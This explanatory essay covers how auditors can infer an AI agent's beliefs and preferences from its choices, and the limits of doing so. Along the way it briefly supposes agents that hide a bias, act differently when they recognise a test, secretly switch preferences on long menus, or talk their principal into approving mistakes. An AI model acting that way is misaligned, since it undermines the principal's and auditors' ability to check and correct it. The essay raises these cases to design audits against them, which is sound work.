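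Suppose an agent reports a 20% risk when it acts as if the risk were 50%. If it follows the clinic's instruction to weigh a missed case four times as heavily as an unnecessary treatment, it will start treating at a reported risk of about 6%, because that is what it reports when it acts as if the risk were 20%. An agent that acts on the risk it reports will start treating at 20%. An agent that ignores the instruction could also start at 20%, so the auditor has to try several ratios. Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

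Of the three models whose thresholds were plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. The two weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, were further off, and weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier steering experiment, although GPT-5.6 Terra is newer than the models in that experiment and these decisions had no option to defer. Even if the thresholds match at every ratio, the agent could still have a hidden bias, but only if it also misapplied every instruction by exactly the amount needed to conceal that bias.

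For each case, Smolin and Wilder also inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the model's other responses. This worked well for the most capable models. For the best of them, one reported probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Asking for a probability may therefore be enough with a strong model, but a weak one needs more elaborate measurement.

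The probability an agent reports can also depend on when it is asked. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which reasoning the model had produced. A probability from a separate session may therefore differ from the one the agent reached when it decided. An auditor can instead copy the session after the agent has reasoned about a case, then ask for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other, so that both answers follow from the same reasoning.

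Other evidence suggests that reported probabilities do carry over to decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success the models reported. However, the standard was lenient, since it allowed any utility function that increased with wealth.

### Testing for one belief and one utility function

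An auditor can also test, without using reported probabilities, whether any belief could explain the agent's choices. The hypothesis is subjective expected utility, in which the agent has its own probabilities for the outcomes and one utility function for money. Afriat's theorem can't test this hypothesis because it covers every kind of utility function.

Suppose a company's agent buys protection against changes in fuel prices. Asset A pays $1 a unit if prices rise next month, and asset B pays $1 a unit if they don't. Nobody tells the agent how likely a rise is.

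| Budget | Prices of A and B | Units of A and B bought |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2, $1 | 4, 2 |
| $20 | $1, $1 | 8, 12 |

The purchases satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost $28 at the first prices. But no single belief explains them if the agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral, meaning that having more money never makes an extra dollar worth more to it.

In the first purchase, the agent bought more of A although A cost twice as much. It would therefore have more money if fuel prices rose than if they didn't, so an extra dollar would be worth no more to it after a rise. This means it must believe that a rise is at least twice as likely as no rise. In the second purchase, the assets cost the same and it bought more of B, so it must believe that a rise is no more likely than no rise, which contradicts the first belief.

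Echenique and Saito (2015) found a condition that catches every contradiction of this kind, the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility (SARSEU). As Andrews sets it out, the auditor lists pairs of payouts from the agent's purchases, subject to three rules:

- The first payout in each pair is larger than the second.
- Each outcome appears as often in first place as in second place.
- Each purchase appears as often in first place as in second place.

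For each pair, the auditor divides the price of the first payout by the price of the second. The agent passes only if the product of these ratios is at most 1 for every list that follows the rules. In the fuel example, the list pairs 4 units of A with 2 units of B from the first purchase, and 12 units of B with 8 units of A from the second. The product is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, so the agent fails.

The rules work by cancelling what the auditor doesn't know. When an agent chooses its best bundle, each payout's price is proportional to the outcome's probability times the value of an extra dollar in that outcome. Because outcomes and purchases appear equally often on both sides, the probabilities and the constants of proportionality cancel. Only the values of an extra dollar remain, and these can't be higher for the larger payouts.

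The condition is also sufficient, so if the choices satisfy it, some set of probabilities and some concave utility function explain them all. The auditor can check all the possible lists together with a linear program.

Andrews also proposes an index for the size of a violation. The calculation shrinks the larger payout in each pair by multiplying it by a factor e, and drops the pair if that payout is no longer larger. The index is the highest e at which the condition holds. In the fuel example it is 8/12, or 0.67, because shrinking 12 units to 8 removes one of the two pairs needed for the contradiction.

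According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run this test on a language model. In Echenique, Imai and Saito's *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, most participants' choices were consistent with some utility function. They also responded to prices in the direction that subjective expected utility predicts, but not strongly enough to satisfy it. An auditor should therefore expect many principals to fail the test.

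An agent that fails the test is not always at fault. The *Supplement to “Savage in the Market”* shows that several well-known alternatives to subjective expected utility can violate the condition. One common reason for departing from subjective expected utility is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) notes that this preference leads people to make choices that seem inconsistent with any fixed belief. A principal might want her agent to be cautious in this way when it has little information.

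A failure also doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs or its preferences were unstable. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) measures how much an analyst must adjust expected utility theory to fit the data. The analyst can let the beliefs, the prices, or the weight on utility in each outcome vary between purchases. Andrews points out that all three adjustments give the same measure, so the auditor can't tell from its size which of them changed.

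### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

Even if the agent passes the test, that doesn't establish what it believes, because the test assumes that a given amount of money is equally valuable in every outcome. This is often false. For example, a company with a fleet of trucks may need cash more when fuel prices rise.

Suppose one agent thinks prices will rise with probability 2/3 and values money equally whether or not they do. Another thinks the probability is 1/2 but values money twice as much if prices rise. Both give twice as much weight to payouts after a rise, so they will make the same purchases at any prices and with any budget.

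This is called state-dependent utility. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that any belief that gives every outcome some chance can explain the same preferences. The analyst only has to multiply each outcome's utility by its old probability and divide by its new one. An agent that seems to think a rise has a probability of 2/3 could just as well think it has a probability of 1% and care far more about having money if it happens.

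The clinic's problem has the same structure. A missed case is possible only if the patient is ill, and a false alarm only if the patient is healthy. Weighing a missed case four times as heavily therefore has the same effect on the agent's decisions as overstating the odds of illness fourfold.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that choices can still show whether an explanation exists in which utility is the same in every outcome, but that other data are needed to show that this explanation is true. If the fuel agent had passed, the auditor could have said that its purchases were consistent with a particular belief and a constant value of money, but not that the agent held that belief.

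Echenique and Saito also have a weaker version of their condition that allows state-dependent utility. The two fuel purchases that failed the original test fit a utility function of this kind. In one such function, the weighted value of an extra dollar after a rise falls from 2 to 1 as the payout grows from $4 to $8, while the value of an extra dollar without a rise stays at 1. The company might consider this sensible, since the first few dollars after a rise would keep its trucks running.

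The auditor could tell the agent that the company values money equally in both outcomes, then repeat the problems. If the purchases change, either the original ones reflected a difference in the value of money or the instruction affected the agent in some other way, as the stated probabilities did in the clinical experiments. If the purchases stay the same, the agent may already have valued money equally in both outcomes, or it may have ignored the instruction.

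## What choice data cannot settle

An auditor can't always learn what an agent or its principal wants by collecting more choices. If two explanations predict the same choice in every problem, no amount of choice data can distinguish them. So choices alone can't separate an agent's beliefs from its preferences, or show whether it obeys its principal or shares the principal's preferences. The same difficulty arises when a principal makes mistakes or an agent misreads its options, and a related difficulty arises when a task takes several steps.

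### Mistakes that look like preferences

Suppose a traveller makes 40 bookings on a website that sells insurance for $25. She buys the insurance on all 20 bookings where the website has already ticked the insurance box, and on none of the 20 where the box is empty. At least five explanations are consistent with these choices.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Insurance on every trip | Doesn't notice empty boxes |
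| No insurance on any trip | Doesn't notice ticked boxes |
| Whatever the website suggests | Picks what she wants most |
| The opposite of what the website suggests | Picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Never changes a box |

An agent that copied her would match all 40 choices. That is ideal if she wants whatever the website suggests. If she never wants insurance, the agent would waste $500 over those trips, and if she always wants it, the agent would leave her uninsured on half of them. Another thousand bookings would not help, because all five explanations predict the same choice for each.

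Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

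Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific way to choose among many, makes matters worse here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any full explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three rows of the table come close to this minimum because each adds only a short instruction, such as "she wants whatever she does". A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify when she errs and by how much. Simplicity also can't rule out an explanation that reverses both the wants and the planner, so that she wants the opposite and always picks the worst, because the reversal adds almost nothing to the length.

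Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in one character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable but don't define "reasonable" precisely. They also argue only informally that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones. But their basic point doesn't depend on settling either issue, because nobody has proposed a measure of simplicity that reliably picks out the sensible explanation.

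They propose adding normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people want or how people err that no observation can establish. Even a weak one can be very informative. Suppose the traveller had unticked three of the 20 ticked boxes and had never ticked an empty one. If the auditor assumes that she changes a box only when she notices it and wants to, the auditor can conclude that she doesn't want insurance and that her other 17 purchases were oversights, which cost her $425.

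The most common assumption is that people make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. This rules out the explanation that a person always picks what they want least. It works badly when mistakes are systematic, because an error that someone makes every time looks like a strong preference. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that any list of biases may leave out an important one. Other researchers try to learn the biases from data, but they still need to limit what kinds of error are possible.

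The auditor can also point out the insurance box and ask the traveller what she wants. This is usually the best evidence available, though it relies on the assumption that she chooses better when she is paying attention. Her judgement of her own mistakes may also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about which of two answers to a choice puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds.

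Choice data alone cannot separate a principal's preferences from her systematic errors. An auditor can reasonably dismiss the extreme case, in which she wants the opposite of everything she buys, but smaller systematic errors are a real problem, and the earlier methods in an audit don't avoid it. For example, an auditor who treats a principal's noise as symmetric is assuming that she has no consistent bias. The auditor should state that assumption in the report and say which findings would change if it were wrong.

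### When the agent misreads the menu

An agent can also make systematic mistakes about which options are available. *Choice via AI* represents this with an interpretation, which replaces each menu S with the menu I(S) that the agent thinks it faces. The agent then picks its favourite option from I(S). The auditor sees the real menu and the pick, but not the interpretation.

The model assumes only that the interpretation is monotonic, meaning that if every option in menu S is also in menu T, then everything in I(S) is also in I(T). This allows limited inferences about preferences. Suppose the agent picks the overnight flight from one menu and the daytime flight from a larger menu that contains the first. The overnight flight was in the agent's reading of the smaller menu, so it was also in the agent's reading of the larger one. The agent therefore prefers the daytime flight to the overnight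 flight. A set of choices fits the model if and only if these comparisons never form a cycle, a condition named No Shifted Cycles in the paper.

But the comparisons can leave most of the ranking open. In one example from the paper, an agent's choices from three options establish only that it prefers the first to the second. This would happen with the three flights from earlier if the agent behaved as follows:

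| Flights on offer | Agent recommends |
|---|---|
| Any menu with the daytime flight | Daytime |
| Overnight, non-stop | Overnight |
| Overnight only | Overnight |
| Non-stop only | Overnight |

The principal ranks the daytime flight first, the overnight flight second and the non-stop last, and the agent's recommendation matches her choice whenever there is more than one flight to choose from. The agent prefers the daytime flight to the overnight one, because it recommends the overnight flight when the only alternative is the non-stop and switches when the daytime flight is also available. However, it never recommends the non-stop and may never have registered that it exists, so its own ranking could put the non-stop first, second or last. If it ranks the non-stop first and an update lets it register that flight, it will start booking $380 flights where the principal wants a $210 one.

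The problem is visible in the last row of the table, where the agent recommends a flight that isn't on the menu. One-option menus take little effort to test, but they are easy to forget because they look pointless.

*Choice via AI* also gives a stronger condition, double monotonicity, that restores identification. It requires that I(S) be contained in I(T) only if S is contained in T. The paper proves that an agent satisfying this condition can at most swap the options' labels, so it never treats two different options as the same or loses one. The auditor can then read the labels off the one-option menus and work out the whole ranking from the other choices. The agent in the table fails the condition because it makes the same recommendation for the overnight flight alone and for the non-stop alone.

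An agent can satisfy double monotonicity and still give terrible advice. Suppose it ranks flights in the same order as the principal, but it reads the daytime flight as the overnight one, the overnight one as the non-stop, and the non-stop as the daytime one. Offered the daytime and overnight flights, it thinks it is choosing between the overnight flight and the non-stop. It recommends the overnight flight because it mistakes it for the non-stop, which it prefers. An auditor who assumed the agent had read the menu correctly would conclude that it preferred the overnight flight to the daytime one, when in fact it prefers the daytime one.

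If the interpretation is monotonic and the agent's choices from every possible menu satisfy WARP, the auditor can rule out such swaps and recover the ranking. The paper shows that without monotonicity, choices can reveal nothing about the ranking, even if every recommendation was on the menu, because the agent may have read each menu as containing only the option it picked.

The assumption is restrictive because it implies that an agent that notices a flight on a short list will also notice it on a long one, and an agent that reads 200 search results could easily miss it. The best remedy is for the auditor to find out what the agent read, either by checking its log or by asking it to list the available flights before it chooses. If the list omits the non-stop, the auditor can't infer anything about the non-stop from the agent's choice. Asking for a list may also make the agent read more carefully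 than usual, though.

The auditor can make the corresponding mistake about the principal. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* gives the example of someone who cleans a house using only dry methods, perhaps to keep his clothes dry. An observer who thought he had also considered mopping might conclude he didn't mind a dirty floor.

### Tasks with several steps

Many agents take a series of steps rather than making one choice from a menu. To buy a ticket, an agent may search for a discount code, apply it, and then pay. Researchers describe such an agent's preferences with a reward function, which gives each step a number, and assume that the agent tries to maximise the total. Inferring the rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

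Suppose that a shop's discount codes always work, and that an agent always searches for one. Two reward functions could explain this:

| Step | Agent that wants discounts | Agent that likes searching |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a code | −5 | 25 |
| Pay the discounted price | 30 | 0 |
| Pay the full price | 0 | 0 |

Searching and then paying the discounted price is worth 25 to both agents, and paying the full price straight away is worth 0. Both agents always search. If their choices were noisy, they would search equally often, because the difference in value between the two options is the same for both agents.

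Now suppose both agents move to a shop where they know codes never work. Searching is worth −5 to the agent that wants discounts, so it stops. The other agent keeps searching and wastes time on every purchase. An auditor who had seen the agents only in the original shop could not have predicted which one would keep searching.

This example is closely related to a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each situation s any number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for the end of the task. For every step from s to a new situation s′, add

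γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the current one. This is called potential shaping, and it never changes which behaviour is best. Whatever the agent gains on entering a situation, it gives back on leaving. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other added reward comes with this guarantee.

In the example, γ is 1 and the discounted checkout has a potential of 30. Shaping adds 30 for arriving there and subtracts 30 for leaving, which turns the left-hand column of the table into the right-hand one. Because the added 30 is for arriving rather than for searching, both agents would stop searching in the new shop. But searching always led to the discounted checkout in the old shop, so the agent's choices there can't show whether the reward was for arriving or for searching.

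Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much remains unknown about the rewards of an agent that chooses noisily but favours better actions. Whatever value the auditor assigns to being in each situation, exactly one reward function explains the agent's behaviour. For example, with 10 situations and three possible actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The agent's choice probabilities provide only 20 independent facts, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 10 unknowns even with unlimited data. The auditor learns still less from an agent that never makes mistakes, because its choices don't show how much better the best action was.

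More observations in the same shop therefore give a more precise estimate of the agent's behaviour without reducing the number of reward functions that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides guarantees for finite samples, but only for the one reward function that its method selects from those that fit.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that it matters only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. If the agent will always work in the shop where the auditor tested it, the auditor doesn't need to know why it searches.

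Even a small change of environment can make two agents that used to make the same choices behave differently. Suppose codes work half the time. One agent gets a reward of 25 from every search, while another gets 1,000 from a success and loses 950 from a failure. Both average 25, so they behave identically. If the success rate falls to 40%, the first agent still averages 25, but the second loses 170 on average and stops searching. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the probabilities of what happens next have changed, the average reward in the new environment could be any value. This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the action and not on its outcome, though the one in the table remains.

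The obvious remedy is to test the agent in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are typically enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, if the agent's reward function is the same in both and the environments differ enough. Changing how much the agent cares about later steps can also work. An agent that gave the next step a tenth of its usual weight would search only if it liked searching, because the discount would be worth 3 to it, less than the search's cost of 5.

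A second shop where codes always work would add no information, however different its products were. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition. Data from two environments can't distinguish two reward functions if shaping can turn one into the other in both environments, even if it takes different potentials in each. Cao and colleagues add that, if the environments are only slightly different, small errors in the estimated behaviour can produce large errors in the rewards. An auditor should therefore substantially change what the agent's intermediate steps achieve, and tell the agent about the change.

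Asking the agent to compare parts of a task can also help. The agent that wants discounts would rather do nothing than search for a code and then stop, while the agent that likes searching would rather search. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons, even when noisy, can determine the reward for every possible step. This requires unlimited data, a known form of noise, and an agent whose answers about hypothetical steps match what it does. The clinical experiments give some reason to doubt that the answers would match.

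### Choices outside the test

Even a well-identified preference may not govern every choice. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) models a chooser with two preferences, where the menu determines which one applies. For example, a parent might let a child choose from small menus but take over when there are more options. A manager might leave small decisions to a subordinate and make the big ones herself.

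An AI agent could similarly follow its principal's ranking when there are three flights or fewer, and otherwise book the fastest flight. An auditor could take ten flights, test all 45 pairs and all 120 trios, and find perfect agreement. Yet the agent would ignore the principal's preferences on every real search that returned more than three flights. Audits that use only short lists therefore have a serious weakness, even though short lists reduce other distortions.

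Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also show how to detect the switch. If the agent books the non-stop from a long list, then books something else after the auditor removes some of the other flights, no single preference can explain both choices. In their model of monotone ownership, once the agent has switched to the second preference, adding flights to the menu never returns it to the first. The auditor can therefore find the length at which the switch occurs in about eight tests, by starting with a list of 200 flights that includes both the daytime flight and the non-stop and repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. The agent might have overlooked the daytime flight in the long list, so the auditor should check the log before concluding that the agent has a second preference.

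Choices with small stakes can be just as uninformative about choices with large ones. Suppose a principal has $50,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, while her agent tries to maximise the expected amount of money. Both would accept a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10, even if the auditor multiplied the amounts by 100. If the stakes kept rising in the same proportion, she would refuse once the possible loss exceeded about $4,545, but the agent would still accept. For example, it would risk $30,000 of her money for an even chance of winning $33,000, an expected gain of $1,500.

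In theory, the auditor could detect this difference with a small bet, because the principal would refuse to risk $100 to win $100.10 and the agent would accept. But the bet matters so little to either of them that ordinary noise in their choices would hide the difference. If the auditor instead fit a utility function to the small bets and extrapolated, the conclusion about large bets would depend mostly on the choice of function. Asking the principal about a few large hypothetical bets gives better evidence, even if people don't always do what they say they would.

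Past choices also may not show what a principal would prefer when a new kind of option appears. If a night train starts running, her flight bookings may show what she pays to save an hour, but not how well she sleeps on trains. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and recent language models have shown signs of recognising evaluations.

No finite test covers every choice an agent might face, so an auditor has to assume that patterns seen in the test continue outside it. This assumption is safer when the test problems are a random sample of the agent's actual work, including its longest lists and most expensive purchases.

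### Whether the principal's choices are the right standard

The problems so far have been about finding out what the principal or the agent wants. A test of agreement also assumes that the agent should do what the principal's choices imply, and that assumption is sometimes wrong.

For example, the principal's preferences may have changed. Suppose a traveller took the overnight flight on all 30 bookings she made before she had a child, and the daytime flight on all 10 she has made since. An agent that follows her current preference and books only daytime flights matches 10 of her 40 choices, while an agent that still books overnight flights matches 30. The auditor can fix this by using only choices made after the change, if there are enough of them and the principal says when the change happened.

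It is harder to know what to do if the agent caused the change in preferences. A traveller whose agent has booked non-stop flights for six months may come to prefer them, and the agent will then pass a test based on her latest choices. She may have discovered something she likes, or she may have got used to an expense she would have been happier without. Tan and colleagues point out that an AI system serving a person's current preferences may push those preferences in undesirable directions, and that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. A record of her choices from before she used the agent would at least show the auditor that they had changed.

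In other cases, the principal may have no preference to match. Tan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and that some options are hard to compare because they serve different values. Suppose a traveller can't decide between a flight that gets her to a client meeting and one that gets her home for her sister's birthday. If she were exactly indifferent, a $20 discount on either flight would lead her to choose it. If she still can't decide, she probably can't rank the two flights. Her record doesn't support an agent's choice of either one, so a good assistant would leave the decision to her.

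These points are part of Tan and colleagues' broader case against making preferences the target of AI alignment. They also argue that preferences from one context often don't carry over to another, that social pressure can shape preferences in ways that harm the person who holds them, and that some preferences are unacceptable because satisfying them would hurt other people. For example, an agent that helped a furious customer harass a hotel manager might match its principal's preferences perfectly.

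Tan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, one that is open about its uncertainty, respects the values behind a request as well as the request itself, and refuses to harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this when they ask people to rate a model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters' preferences are then evidence about a standard rather than the standard itself.

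This objection to judging a general assistant by a pooled test is convincing, but it is much weaker for the agents an auditor is most likely to test this way. Tan and colleagues accept preference matching for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries and planning travel. In such tasks, people usually know how they want to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort.

Preferences are also easier to audit. Two auditors who apply the same test to the same choices will get the same result, but they could easily disagree about whether an agent was a good assistant. That matters when the agent's provider has a financial interest in the outcome. A company that earns a fee on each sale could describe every expensive purchase as serving the customer's deeper values. If the standard is what the customer herself chose, the company has to explain each departure from it.

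Under this standard, an agent fails when it corrects a traveller's mistake, such as choosing a tight connection or buying unwanted insurance. An auditor who reports only the match rate will therefore make the more helpful agent look worse.

One solution is to have the principal review the cases where she and the agent chose differently. Suppose an agent matches 34 of her 40 bookings. The auditor shows her both options for the other six, with the relevant facts, and she prefers the agent's choice in four. The auditor can then report a match rate of 85%, and add that the principal either made the same choice as the agent or preferred the agent's choice on review in 95% of cases. The auditor should hide which choice was the agent's and get the facts from another source, because the agent could otherwise persuade her to approve its mistakes. The auditor still has to assume that the principal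 judges better with the facts in front of her than she did when she booked, which choices alone can't establish.

The agent can avoid much of the conflict by asking her before it acts. If it tells her that the insurance box is ticked and asks whether she wants the cover, she can correct the mistake herself, and the agent can follow her answer. Asking takes some of her time, so it makes more sense for a $600 fare than for a $3 coffee.
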